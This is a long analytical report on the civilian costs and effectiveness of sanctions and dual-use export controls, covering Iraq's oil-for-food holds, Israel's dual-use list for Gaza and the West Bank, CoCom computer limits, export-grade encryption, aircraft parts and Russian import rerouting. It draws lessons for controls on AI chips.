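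Three later surveys, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, asked women across Iraq about every child they had given birth to. All three put the child death rate for 1995–2000 at around 40 per 1,000. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 survey to get the sanctions lifted, either during the interviews or when clerks entered the data. An earlier survey, in Baghdad in 1995, had also used government staff, and researchers estimated from it that 567,000 children had died. When interviewers went back with foreign supervisors, many mothers did not confirm the deaths recorded in that survey. The UN later revised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy for 2000–05 from 57 years to 70.

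GICJ, a campaign group in Geneva, attacked Dyson and Cetorelli's finding in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*. Demographers had disagreed about the death toll long before. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, a study of Iraqi children's health, cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 extra child deaths in 1991–98 and another of at most 68,000 in 1991–96. Later surveys can also miss deaths that mothers prefer not to discuss. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected this and interviewed every household again, but the rates stayed low. Dyson and Cetorelli have the better case, since three surveys agree and the governments that followed Saddam had no reason to understate child deaths under him.

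The sanctions may still have done harm. Iraq's child death rate stopped falling as fast as its neighbours', and by 2010–15 it was about twice theirs. Dyson and Cetorelli blame Saddam's rule and consider sanctions a very small part of the problem. But if Iraq would otherwise have kept up with Jordan and Syria, even a flat death rate means extra deaths, and we cannot tell from surveys how many were due to war, misrule or sanctions.

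The expert panel checked the survey's procedures and missed the fraud, which later surveys by other people exposed. This suggests that data from a sanctioned country should be checked against independent surveys. A sanctioned government may also understate harm, for example by hiding shortages to show that a chip embargo has failed. The Iraqi figures do not undermine the two main cross-country studies, because Iraq is not among Gutmann's 98 countries and Rodríguez and colleagues used UN data from after the revision.

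### Who loses and who is spared

Within the target country, poor people usually lose the most. Gutmann and colleagues cite several studies that found more poverty and inequality under sanctions. Dyson and Cetorelli note that some of these studies repeat the false Iraqi figures, though as background, so the error does not by itself discredit their results.

Public budgets offer better evidence of who is spared. Gutmann and colleagues found that public spending on health fell by 17.7% over a five-year episode of sanctions. In the first year, deaths of children under five rose by about 4 per 1,000 births and cholera deaths rose by 83%. They compare their results with those of McLean and Whang, who found that sanctioned governments cut spending on disaster preparedness by 12% and left military spending alone. This is the same displacement effect seen with ball bearings, here in public spending.

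Countries with more democracy, less repression and less conflict also lost fewer years of life. Under US sanctions, only countries that scored below average on these measures suffered a significant loss. Women lost more years than men under both UN and US sanctions. Gutmann and colleagues suggest this is because failing health services stop providing obstetric care and families short of money may get treatment for the male earner first.

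National averages can hide severe harm to small groups of patients, because a disaster for a few thousand people would barely change a country's life expectancy. *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, a review of 59 studies, reports that Iranians with multiple sclerosis paid more of their own treatment costs under sanctions, and that some fell into poverty. Alena Douhan, a UN rapporteur on sanctions, reports through Think Global Health that deaths among Iranians with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, rose sixfold between 2018 and 2022. Such figures need an independent check, as Iraq showed.

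Sanctions sometimes hurt the powerful too. They can set off financial crises that hurt the rich, and Egorov and colleagues found that military contracts gave firms in Russia little protection. Targeted sanctions, which apply to named people and firms, don't reliably spare everyone else. Gutmann and colleagues compared 46 country-years of targeted UN sanctions with 16 of broader UN sanctions and found a smaller loss of life under the targeted ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

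### What carries over to a control on one class of goods

The death toll from broad sanctions does not apply to a ban on accelerators, which leaves the target free to trade for food and medicine. Gutmann's sample also does not include Russia, and it includes China only as a country without sanctions. In CESifo (2023), a press release about this line of research, his co-author Neumeier says that past sanctions fell mostly on small economies, so they are of little use for predicting the effects on a large one. Rodríguez and colleagues add that governments now use sanctions more intensively than in past decades, which makes old averages a weaker guide to new measures.

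The weapons result partly supports narrow controls, because it suggests that restricting military goods does less harm than restricting trade in general. But a legally narrow restriction can still do harm. Gutmann and colleagues found that "mild" UN sanctions, mostly arms and travel bans, led to about as many lost years of life as severe ones. They suggest that arms bans often cover dual-use items that hospitals need to run and repair medical equipment. The finding is uncertain because there were only 18 country-years of harsher UN sanctions to compare, but the mechanism applies directly to chips, which are dual-use by nature.

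A boycott of minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how much harm a narrow measure can do. It followed an American law of 2010 that aimed to stop warlords from profiting from certain mines. Parker and colleagues, whose study Gutmann's team describes, found that infant deaths in villages near those mines rose by more than 140%, and that mothers bought less health care for their babies. The boycott covered only a few minerals, but local families depended on them for income. An assessor of a chip control should therefore ask who earns a living from the restricted trade as well as who uses the goods. The people who earn a living from accelerators are mostly engineers and data-centre staff, who could cope with lost income more easily than Congolese miners.

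The displacement of shortages onto civilians carries over most directly to compute controls, because it depends more on the government's priorities than on the goods. A state that cuts clinics before its army when money is short will probably do the same when computing is short. But the effect on patients would be slower scans or delayed research, which would not show up in national death rates. The UN's refusals to let Iraq import particular dual-use goods may be a better parallel for compute restrictions than broad sanctions are.

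## Evidence from dual-use lists applied to whole populations: Iraq and the Palestinian territories

In Iraq from 1996, and in the Palestinian territories since the 2000s, officials let civilian trade continue but checked it item by item for goods an armed force could use. The controls covered goods that whole populations depend on, such as pumps, fertiliser and cement. Neither place bought many advanced chips, so the lessons for compute controls are more about how to run the controls than about which goods to restrict.

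### How a contract reached Iraq

The UN embargo of August 1990 stopped almost all of Iraq's trade. Six years later Iraq accepted an exception, the oil-for-food programme, which let its government sell oil and spend part of the proceeds on civilian goods. The programme ran from December 1996 until the American invasion of March 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, a history of the programme, describes how a purchase worked:

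1. Iraq sold oil at a price that UN overseers had reviewed. The buyer paid into an account under UN control at the New York branch of a French bank. From late 2000, 59% of the money was for goods in the areas that Baghdad governed. Most of the rest went to victims of the invasion of Kuwait and to the Kurdish north.
2. For each six-month phase, the Iraqi government planned how to divide the expected revenue among food, medicine, electricity and other needs, then signed contracts with foreign suppliers.
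3. The supplier's government sent the contract to the UN, whose staff passed it to the Sanctions Committee. Every member of the Security Council had a seat there.
4. The Committee worked by consensus, so a contract went ahead if nobody objected. Any member could place a hold on it, which stopped the purchase until that member was satisfied.
5. After approval, the bank guaranteed payment. Inspectors from a private firm, latterly the Swiss company Cotecna, confirmed at the border that the goods had arrived, and the bank paid the supplier.
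6. The Iraqi government distributed the goods, largely through rationing, and about 158 UN staff visited warehouses and markets to check.

A member could place a hold without persuading any other member. *Oil for Food* (2002), an article by the British group Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, reported that $1.4 billion worth of contracts were stalled because a member had asked for more information and then done nothing after the supplier provided it.

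### Why holds multiplied, and what they stopped

UN weapons inspectors were responsible for checking dual-use goods at the border and again wherever Iraq used them. While the inspectors were out of the country from December 1998 to November 2002, some of the staff who monitored rations took over, without training in weapons inspection. Nobody could say with confidence whether a pump had gone to a waterworks or a chemical weapons plant, so the United States and Britain examined dual-use goods much more closely and placed many holds on them.

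According to the United Nations, 1,651 applications worth $3.7 billion were on hold on 31 May 2001. The total peaked in late June 2002 at 2,202 applications worth more than $5.4 billion, according to the UN Security Council's *Annual report of the Security Council Committee established by resolution 661 (1990)* (2003). A campaign group calculated that holds covered 17.9% of the value of all applications in May 2002. In January 2002, the share was 30.5% for water and sanitation and 29.7% for electricity.

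The applications that came off hold later in 2002 included medicines, laboratory supplies, medical and water-treatment equipment, generators and pumps, in which UN experts found nothing of concern. The Committee had also put holds on trucks, forklifts and communications gear, which the UN considered crucial for storing and moving food and medicine.

The United States replied that 90% of contracts went through and that the holds had minimal impact. An earlier UN count put the share at 78%, with 10,183 of 13,038 applications approved by 30 November 2000, though some of the others may still have been pending. The larger problem with the American defence is that one held contract can stop a whole project. If a power station's control equipment is on hold, the turbines from nine approved contracts sit idle.

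The head of the programme, Benon Sevan, complained that the Committee was holding up computers that anyone could buy in Baghdad's shops. RFE/RL reported that he compared the Committee to a dead-letter office for contracts. Sevan was not a neutral witness, since an Iraqi newspaper later named him among people who had allegedly received oil vouchers from Saddam Hussein's government. He denied receiving any, and the UN's figures on holds do not rely on his account.

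Iraq's government also caused delays. UN reports criticised it for ordering essential supplies slowly and for failing to move money between sectors when needs changed. The US and British governments put most of the blame on Iraq, while UN administrators blamed both sides.

### The security case

American officials had a recent reason to be careful about dual-use exports to Iraq. According to *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a report by the Wisconsin Project, which opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, the US Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, most of them dual-use. In early 1988 it approved machine tools and lasers worth $1.4 million for a company that bought equipment for Iraq's Scud missiles, even though the application mentioned rocket cases. It took ten days to approve more than $2 million of quartz crystals for ground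 radar. It also licensed $200,000 of computers for the laboratory that designed Iraq's nuclear weapons.

The total counts licences, not shipments, so it may overstate what Iraq received. The buyers also included the irrigation and education ministries and the University of Baghdad, but the Wisconsin Project argues that any sensitive item in Iraq was available to the military, regardless of the use stated in the licence application. If that is right, holding up pumps when no inspectors were in the country was a reasonable precaution.

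But officials could have identified the worst of these cases from the applicants' names and stated uses, without suspecting ordinary buyers. The Commerce Department did not consult the officials who would have noticed. An interdepartmental committee that reviewed nuclear-related exports saw only 24 of the 771 approvals. Proper referral would probably have stopped the sales to the missile programme without blocking the irrigation ministry's computers.

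A UN-appointed inquiry estimated that Saddam's government made $12.8 billion in illicit income between 1990 and 2003. About $1.8 billion came through the relief programme: $1.58 billion in kickbacks from suppliers of civilian goods and $229 million in surcharges on oil. The other $11 billion came from trade outside the programme, mostly oil sales to Jordan and Syria. The United States and other Committee members knew about these sales and did not stop them. Some of the illicit money bought military supplies.

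Holds did nothing about this. Reviewers asked what the goods were, and nobody checked whether Iraq was paying a fair price for them. Cotecna says it offered to check prices and the UN turned it down. The Committee examined pumps closely while almost nobody monitored the cash the regime could spend freely, which was a much larger threat.

### The Goods Review List

The Security Council tried twice to reduce the holds. In December 1999 it told the Committee to draw up lists of goods that would no longer need its review. Lists for food, education, medicine and farm equipment took effect in March 2000, followed by water and sanitation in August 2000, housing in February 2001 and electricity in May 2001. Yet the value of contracts on hold rose by about 40% in the year to May 2002. Goods that were not on the lists could still be put on hold.

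In May 2002, Council Resolution 1409 made approval the default. It created the Goods Review List of dual-use items that needed scrutiny and allowed everything else. From July, the UN's weapons inspection unit and the International Atomic Energy Agency checked each contract against the list. If they found no listed items, UN staff approved the contract without asking the Committee. Otherwise, the Committee decided on the listed items. A member that wanted to stop a type of pump now had to get it onto the list, which required the Council's agreement. In December 2002 the Council agreed to add 36 items that the United States said Iraq could use against an American attack.

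By the end of 2002, UN staff had processed 4,563 applications worth $8.6 billion under the new rules. Only 193, or 4.2%, contained a listed item. Most of these items were heavy vehicles, but they also included veterinary vaccines and corrosion-resistant pumps. The Committee still decided a few cases, and it turned down 53 of the 74 it had completed.

The experts also reassessed 1,860 old applications from the backlog. They found no listed goods in 969 of them, worth more than $1.6 billion, and UN staff approved these. The Committee had therefore been blocking hundreds of contracts that a technical check against a fixed list could clear within months. The experts still had questions about 753 others, worth almost $2.6 billion, so some of the delay probably came from applications that did not describe the goods well enough, a problem that a better list could not fix.

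The Committee kept its old procedure for goods that sellers wanted to send outside the programme, and in 2002 it blocked 4,218 of 8,898 such applications, or 47%. This rate can't fairly be compared with the 4.2% figure, because many of these applications cannot have been serious orders. Together they were worth about $41 billion, nearly four times Iraq's revenue from the programme's oil sales that year.

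Faster approval did not bring faster deliveries. The programme had delivered just over $19 billion of goods by mid-February 2002, according to the United Nations, and $22 billion by mid-May. By the end of October the total was just under $25 billion (United Nations 2002). Deliveries therefore fell from about $1 billion a month before the reform to little more than half that afterwards. Some delay was inevitable because suppliers need time to make and ship goods, but the programme was also short of money. In August, approved contracts worth about $2.4 billion had no funding, the United Nations reported. By the end of October the figure was $2.98 billion, according to a UN report on the website of the Global Policy Forum.

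The shortage of money came largely from a dispute about oil prices. Iraq sold its oil cheaply and demanded an illicit surcharge of 25 to 30 cents a barrel from buyers. To eliminate the surcharge, the Committee began setting prices after the oil had shipped, and many traders stopped buying. Exports fell from 1.95 million barrels a day to 1.28 million between one phase of the programme and the next, although fear of war and a month-long stoppage by Iraq also contributed. According to a Reuters report cited by the British campaigners, by March 2002 the new pricing might have stopped $40 million in illicit payments at a cost of $750 million to the relief programme. The invasion came less than nine months after the new review procedure began, so nobody can say how much the procedure would have helped Iraqi civilians if the programme had had enough money.

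### Israel's list for the West Bank and Gaza

Israel uses the same international lists as other rich countries to control its dual-use exports. For goods going to the Palestinian territories, it adds its own list, set out in a 2008 military order after the armed group Hamas took over Gaza. The Israeli government says it needs the list to protect its citizens from attacks with materials sold for civilian use. Fertiliser and several common chemicals can be used to make explosives, and Israel feared that cement and steel would be used to build tunnels and fortifications.

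The World Bank (2019) studied the system and called for its reform. It counted 56 restricted items for both territories and another 62 for Gaza alone. Some entries were very broad, such as one covering any equipment "containing communication functions", which takes in most modern factory machines, medical devices and home appliances.

A Palestinian firm that wanted to bring in a listed chemical first needed a dealer's permit, which depended on a background check by Israel's internal security service, the Shin Bet. This could take months, and firms said they got no explanation if it failed. The firm then needed a licence for each shipment, valid for 45 days, and could apply only after paying for the goods and shipping them. Telecoms and computer companies reported waits of up to 289 days for a new type of equipment, during which they paid storage fees at an Israeli port. An Israeli competitor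 waited 21 days for an import licence that could last years.

Israeli officials said they eventually approved 95% of West Bank requests. But in 2013 fewer than 20 companies applied, submitting 126 requests. The rest had given up, found substitutes or bought from Israeli middlemen. As with American licences in the 1990s, the low refusal rate was a poor measure of lost trade.

The study's interviews with firms show how the costs arose:

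- Medicines: Drug makers clean their machines with hydrogen peroxide at 30% strength, but the list allowed no more than 18%, so they had to clean repeatedly. In Gaza they could get none, nor any glycerine, which goes into cough syrup. The industry there was working at half its level before 2006.
- Dairy: Without nitric acid for sterilising, producers used a weaker acid that needed more heat. One company burned seven tonnes of gas a day instead of five.
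- Farming: Israel banned fertiliser of the standard strength in 2003, then two weaker grades in 2005 and 2009. Palestinian land yielded about half as much as Jordan's and 43% as much as Israel's in nearly identical conditions, though restrictions on water and land also contributed.
- Furniture: Gaza's workshops, which had employed 6,000 people, fell below a tenth of their earlier capacity. For a time, Israel let in only planks less than 1 cm thick and 5 cm wide. A ban on exports did much of the damage too.
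- Computing: No servers had entered Gaza in five years. One company had waited three years for a decision on a server for the health ministry, even after giving the coordinates of the building where it would stand.

These accounts come from businesses that wanted the rules relaxed, so they may exaggerate. The pattern is plausible, though, because the complaints are specific.

### Where the 6% and 11% come from

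According to the World Bank, relaxing the dual-use list would have added 6% to the West Bank's output and about 11% to Gaza's by 2025, compared with keeping the restrictions, or roughly 0.7% and 1.3% a year over eight years. The figures come from Laursen and Nasser Eddin's *Prospects for growth and jobs in the Palestinian economy*, which uses a computable general equilibrium model. This is a set of equations for what households, firms and the government buy and sell, fitted to a table of who paid whom in a particular year. The modeller changes something, such as the cost of imports, and lets prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. The estimated effect is the difference between this result and a baseline without the change.

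The World Bank's *Economic Monitoring Report to the Ad Hoc Liaison Committee* (2017) models the restrictions as a tax on each industry's inputs. The modellers used surveys to estimate how much storage, transport and border crossing added to the cost of traded goods, then multiplied this by the share of such goods in each industry's inputs. For example, if border costs added 6% to the price of imported materials, and these made up 40% of an industry's costs, the equivalent tax would be 0.06 × 0.40 = 2.4%. The estimated rates were mostly 2–3%. Because the restrictions raise no revenue for the Palestinian treasury, the model sends the proceeds of this tax abroad.

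The World Bank calls its results illustrative, and there are good reasons to take the word seriously:

- The pattern of trade between industries came from a table for 2004, before the blockade of Gaza, which the modellers scaled to 2014.
- Border costs capture goods that arrive late and expensive but not goods that never arrive. The modellers also assumed that productivity would grow faster once trade was freer, partly on their own judgement.
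- The method's published assumptions cover packages of reforms. The Portland Trust's *Palestinian Economic Bulletin* (2017) shows that the trade package combined a shorter dual-use list with free movement in the West Bank and an end to the restrictions on Gaza. A reader cannot see which assumptions produced the 6% and 11%.
- The totals moved between versions. In September 2017 the World Bank expected that lifting all the external restrictions in the model would raise output by 36% in the West Bank and 40% in Gaza. The Portland Trust's summary of the November version gives 28.9% and 27.7%. These gaps are larger than the whole estimated effect of the dual-use list.
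- The model has only one type of household, so it cannot show whether the gains would go to workers or owners.

The model also assigns no value to preventing attacks, so it estimates the cost of the restrictions but not their security benefits.

Better evidence that the list did harm comes from *Security, Trade, and Political Violence* (Amodio, Baccini and Di Maio, 2021), which compares West Bank industries before and after the 2008 restrictions. Output and wages fell in the industries that relied more heavily on restricted materials, relative to the others. Wages also fell in the places where those industries employed more people, and political violence became more likely there. The paper attributes 16% of the violent events in the West Bank between 2008 and 2012 to this effect. Because the method compares places with one another, it misses any effect that the list had everywhere, including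 any attacks it prevented across the whole territory. The results still suggest that a restriction imposed for security can also cause violence, perhaps because people with worse jobs have less to lose.

The war that began in October 2023 made the forecasts for 2025 obsolete, and Gaza's imports are still disputed. In October 2026 Israel said it would stop commercial goods from entering the territory, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Israel Says Commercial Goods Will Not Enter Gaza* (2026). In November the Israeli military body that manages the crossings presented a list of newly approved equipment, including pumps, generators, water tankers and medical devices, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Глава COGAT обсудил с представителями ООН и Совета мира подготовку сектора Газы* (2026). A week later the head of the Shin Bet called for an immediate cut in aid and warned that Hamas was building up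 its military, according to i24NEWS's *Israeli security cabinet clashes over entry of dual-use materials into Gaza* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace faults Israel, Hamas over Gaza tents, aid* reports that Israel still blocks some building materials because they could have military uses.

### Faults the two systems shared

In both systems, the reviewers did not suffer the effects of delay, such as going without clean water, when diplomats in New York held up contracts or Israeli officials left applications unanswered. In 2017 the World Bank proposed a deadline after which an unanswered application would count as approved. Iraq's experience suggests that this would help with neglected applications but not with vague ones, because reviewers who lack information will refuse them before the deadline.

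Reviewers also judged goods one at a time, although civilian services need many goods that work together. The World Bank paid for a sewage works in northern Gaza that needed items from across the dual-use list. Its builders applied for a wheel loader in May 2012, got approval in December 2015 and received it in 2018. Approval delays held up the plant by at least four years and added at least $1.6 million in compensation to contractors. The plant opened only after Israel made it a priority and assigned staff to follow its applications. The UN programme in Iraq had taken a similar approach in February 2002, when its staff began giving the Committee short lists of the held items that mattered most in each sector. A reviewer of compute licences could make the same mistake by approving a hospital's servers and refusing the network switch that connects them.

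Restricted goods were often harder to get legally than illegally. Israeli customs confiscated spare parts for Palestinian stone-cutting companies' machines, but the companies said the same parts often came back under an Israeli importer's name and crossed into the West Bank. Shops in Gaza got network cables through Egypt at twice the price. Rules like these burden the buyers who obey them, but a military with money and smugglers can evade them.

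Finally, both systems relied on refusal where they had no way to check how buyers used the goods. Israel let a few West Bank dairies have full-strength hydrogen peroxide once they had installed round-the-clock cameras. After the 2014 war, it let cement into Gaza for approved rebuilding projects because UN monitors tracked where it went. By the time of the 2019 study, about 80% of the cement needed to rebuild housing had entered this way. Such monitoring depends on access. Israel controlled the crossings and could make cameras a condition of supply, whereas the UN had no inspectors in Iraq for almost four years. A state that restricts chips to a powerful rival is closer to the UN's position.

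## Evidence from controls on industrial economies: computers, encryption, aircraft parts and Russia

People in Iraq and the Palestinian territories mostly had to smuggle in the goods that officials refused them or do without. An industrial economy has better options, because it can build its own version of a denied item or get the original through another country. Both options cost money, and a government can use them for its weapons as easily as for its hospitals.

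### Computers under CoCom

CoCom's members limited computer exports by speed, which they measured in the early 1990s in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The United States now limits AI chip exports in a similar way, using total processing performance (TPP).

Limits on the fastest computers worked fairly well until the mid- to late 1980s. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, explains that supercomputers were huge and rare and that buyers needed prolonged help from the manufacturer, so it was hard to get and run one in secret. Ordinary computers then caught up. In May 1991 CoCom's members estimated that the fastest machines available outside their group ran at 26 MTOPS. A Commerce Department study the next year found machines from Hong Kong, India and Taiwan that exceeded 60 MTOPS. Yet the United States still required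 a licence to export anything above 12.5 MTOPS to most destinations until September 1993, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

Microprocessors were improving fast, and governments could hardly control them because they were small, cheap and on sale everywhere. Buyers could also get round any limit on a single machine by linking ordinary machines to share the work on a problem. In September 1993 the Clinton administration announced that it would raise its general limit from 12.5 to 194 MTOPS. It asked its CoCom partners to go to 500, but they agreed only to 260. Six months later the administration stopped requiring individual licences for computers of up to 1,000 MTOPS, even for most of CoCom's former targets.

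American exporters paid part of the cost of the old limits. The Commerce Department estimated that raising the limit from 12.5 to 194 MTOPS freed about $30 billion of computer exports a year from licensing, roughly half of the computer exports that had needed a licence. The cost to exporters was much smaller, since this trade had gone ahead under licence. But they had been doing paperwork for machines that the government now thought harmless, and nobody knows how many sales they lost. William Perry, then deputy defense secretary, called the burden on exporters significant and added, "I do not know how to quantify it."

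Better figures exist for machine tools, which CoCom also controlled. In 1992 the United States approved 572 applications to export tools on its national security list, worth $454 million, and refused 11, worth $7.4 million. The Office of Technology Assessment found no concrete evidence that export controls had significantly harmed the industry, though it warned that better data might show otherwise.

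Civilians in the Soviet bloc were probably harmed more. Johnston cites a joint study by the American and Russian academies of science, which found in 1991 that Russian industry still could not make the equivalent of the 386, a processor then used in nearly every American desktop computer. Central planning would have left Soviet industry behind even without CoCom, so how much of the gap CoCom caused is unknown.

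Controls on computer exports had some military benefit, but it was limited. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the most powerful computers were never essential for designing fairly sophisticated nuclear weapons, and the United States had designed highly advanced ones on far slower machines. Computers did reduce testing with high explosives, from 180 tests for a 1955 weapon to fewer than five by the mid-1980s. After the Clinton administration relaxed the export limits, American computers turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, and Congress tightened the limits again in 1997.

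### India's supercomputers

In the 1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP/2, an American supercomputer, to model the monsoon, according to a news report of the time reposted by Sikh Heritage Education. India had already exploded a nuclear device and Pakistan was close to doing so. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India* reported in 1986 that American officials feared the computer would make matters worse.

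The United States eventually sold India a less powerful Cray. The meteorologist Jagadish Shukla complained that India had paid full price for "a very ordinary computer" (ThePrint, *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*). The machine went to a weather centre in New Delhi, where it remained under direct American security until 1994 (India Environment Portal, *Fray over Cray*).

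In a second case, Cray built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but officials in Washington argued for two years over how to keep it away from India's weapons programmes. India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. Cray could not find another buyer and ended up using the machine to test spare parts, the journalist Stuart Auerbach reported in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993).

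By then India had its own supercomputer, the PARAM, which linked up to 256 small, readily available processors. The government spent $10 million on it, the same as the price of the Cray, and had a working machine within three years. The latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and PARAMs started at $350,000. Universities in Canada, Britain and Germany bought them, as did two research institutes in Russia.

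The comparison overstates the PARAM's performance, because users had to adapt their programs before they could get that speed. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reports that a former PARAM engineer who had moved to Cray's side compared it to a prototype. Indian scientists did move some forecasting programs to Indian machines, but the weather centre still planned to buy an advanced Cray once it could. Indian machines therefore made up for only part of the loss. Nobody can now establish how much Indian farmers lost, because that depends on how much better the forecasts would have been with the larger Cray.

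Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project thought the policy had met its military aim. He told Auerbach that India's need to develop its own machine vindicated the policy, because being able to make a pistol is no reason to be sold an assault rifle. Cray's representatives replied that the safeguards on the first sale had worked. They cited Indian press reports that the weather centre had turned away engineers who wanted to use its Cray for calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles. Cray had a sale to defend, but the reports are more credible because they were complaints by Indians about the safeguards. Washington could have monitored the second machine, but refusing it encouraged India to build a computer outside US oversight, and India tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

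### Export-grade encryption

Until the late 1990s the United States also controlled exports of encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Longer keys are harder to break, and American companies could export software that used RSA, a common encryption method, only if its keys were no longer than 512 bits (Cryptography Engineering, *Attack of the week*, 2015). The aim was to sell foreigners encryption that was strong enough for everyday use but that American intelligence could still break.

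A web browser in New York had to be able to connect to a server in Paris that had only weak encryption. The designers of SSL, the system that secures web connections, therefore let either side request an "export mode", according to Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015). People could distribute software over the internet without asking the US government, and the Clinton administration lifted most of the rules in 1999, McGuireWoods' *Encryption and the Consequences of Public Policy* notes. But TLS, the successor to SSL, came out the same year and still included export mode.

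In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw they named FREAK. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the server a list of the codes it supports. An attacker between the two, on a café's wireless network for example, could change that message into a request for an export code. If the server still supported one, it replied with a weak key, and many browsers accepted the key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then break the key and read the traffic. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that more than a third of the websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable.

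Logjam followed in May. FREAK depended on mistakes in particular programs, but Logjam used a flaw in TLS itself, so it affected every modern browser. It attacked Diffie-Hellman, a different method in which the two sides use a large prime number to agree on a key. Many servers used the same few primes, and once an attacker had done a long calculation for one prime, they could quickly break each new connection that used it. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, did the calculation for the most common 512-bit prime, which was enough to attack 80% of the servers that still accepted export codes. Initially, 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable, as were 14.8% of the mail servers tested that used one common protocol. A third attack, DROWN, came within a year of FREAK, according to Threatpost.

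These figures count servers open to attack, and the number of people attacked is unknown. But more than 15 years after most of the rules were lifted, they were still exposing Americans, whose security they were never meant to weaken. An estimate of civilian harm made in 1995 would have missed this. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) concluded that the regulations ended up harming people who used modern encryption.

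The risk comes from building a restriction into a product that everybody uses. A rule requiring every AI chip to contain a remote off switch might create this risk, and regulators would need a plan for removing the switch later. A ban on selling fast chips avoids the problem because it doesn't change the chips that other people buy.

### Aircraft parts

Of all technology controls, people most expect those on civil aircraft parts to cause deaths. The United States bars Iran from importing aircraft or aircraft equipment with more than 10% American content. This has made it nearly impossible for Iran to buy new Western airliners and hard to maintain old ones, according to Al Jazeera's *Helicopter crash kills Raisi*. Since 2022, Western sanctions have also stopped Russian airlines from buying parts for their Boeing and Airbus jets.

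Iran had a spike in deadly air accidents from the 1980s to the early 2000s, but its later record is better than one would expect. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, found that Iranian airliners were 23 years old on average but that sanctions had not caused a grave deterioration in safety. Deaths had fallen, as they had in other countries. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) reported that no Iranian airline had had a fatal accident for three years. The Washington Institute's later *Iran's Aviation Accidents Aren't Caused by U.S. Sanctions* attributes the accidents that do happen to mismanagement and corruption. Sanctions could also contribute, since a badly run airline will cope worse without parts.

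In Russia, more than 800 airliner equipment malfunctions led to cancelled flights or emergency landings between January and late November 2025, about four times as many as in the same months of 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). The count comes from a channel that monitors aviation incidents, and better monitoring may explain some of the rise. The channel's figure of just over 200 for 2024 looks like an undercount, since Russia's aviation regulator reported 670 incidents in the first 11 months of 2023, according to Aviation.Travel, although the definitions differ. JACDEC, a company that tracks airline safety, has also recorded a clear jump since 2022, to an average of 66 incidents a year. Its chief executive told The Moscow Times (2025) that part of the increase came from more transparent sources.

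The sanctions have had no clear effect on crashes so far. Across the post-Soviet countries, the rates of accidents and of fatal crashes per million departures rose in 2021 and then fell in 2022, the first year of the sanctions, according to Russia Matters. But fatal crashes of larger aircraft are rare, with three in 2021 and one in 2022. If the true average is two a year, chance alone will produce three or more in about one year out of three, so a 50% rise in danger could go unnoticed for many years.

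There is some reason to expect harm eventually, because *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, a study of 372 airlines in 70 countries, found that airlines in worse financial health had more accidents. The Russian state has so far protected its airlines' finances. It subsidised domestic routes, raised its stake in Aeroflot from 57% to almost 74%, and paid for the purchase of Western jets that Russian airlines had been leasing, according to the Wilson Center's *Russia’s Civil Aviation in the Wake of the Sanctions*.

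Russia cannot easily avoid the effects of controls on aircraft parts by flying its own aircraft. According to 112.ua, the Russian-built Superjet 100 had 56 incidents in 2024, as many as Boeing aircraft, although Russian airlines had 93 Superjets and 188 Boeings. Part of the reason may be that the Superjet's engines, a joint French and Russian design, also need foreign parts.

The ban on aircraft parts harms passengers through cancelled flights and taxpayers through subsidies to airlines. Any increase in deaths is still too small to measure. The military benefit is also hard to find, because airliner parts are of little use in missiles. The ban weakens the army mainly by making the state spend money on airlines.

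### What Russia still imports

Russia is the best-documented case of controls on an industrial economy. Egorov and colleagues compared Russia's imports of products that Western countries banned with its other imports, before and after the invasion. Imports of a banned product from a country that had banned it fell by 55% relative to other trade, and the relative fall was almost 72% by the end of 2023.

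Rerouting through third countries offset about half of the loss. Imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia rose by nearly 150%. Russian customs records, which list both where a good was made and where it was shipped from, show that the friendly countries had made few of these extra goods themselves. About two-thirds of the increase came originally from countries that had imposed sanctions.

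*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) used trademarks and found a different pattern. For industrial and dual-use goods, rerouted Western brands replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade, while a switch to brands from neutral countries replaced another 23% to 40%. The difference matters to civilians because a factory that gets the same German pump through Turkey loses money, but one that buys a worse pump may produce less for years. The two studies define rerouting differently, and false declarations of origin may distort both.

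Researchers disagree about whether Russia imports fewer of the goods most needed for its weapons. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, follow 50 types of product that Western governments treat as critical to the war. They found that the value of these imports fell by more than half for long periods and has not returned to its pre-war level, while China's share rose from 25–30% to around 75–85%. Emlinger and Lefebvre also used the Western list but found that Russia had spent more on these goods. Part of the gap may arise because Risinger and Hilgenstock rely on exporting countries' figures, and traders who fear sanctions have reason to hide sales. Egorov and colleagues also found a larger fall in sanctioned imports when they used exporters' figures instead of Russian ones.

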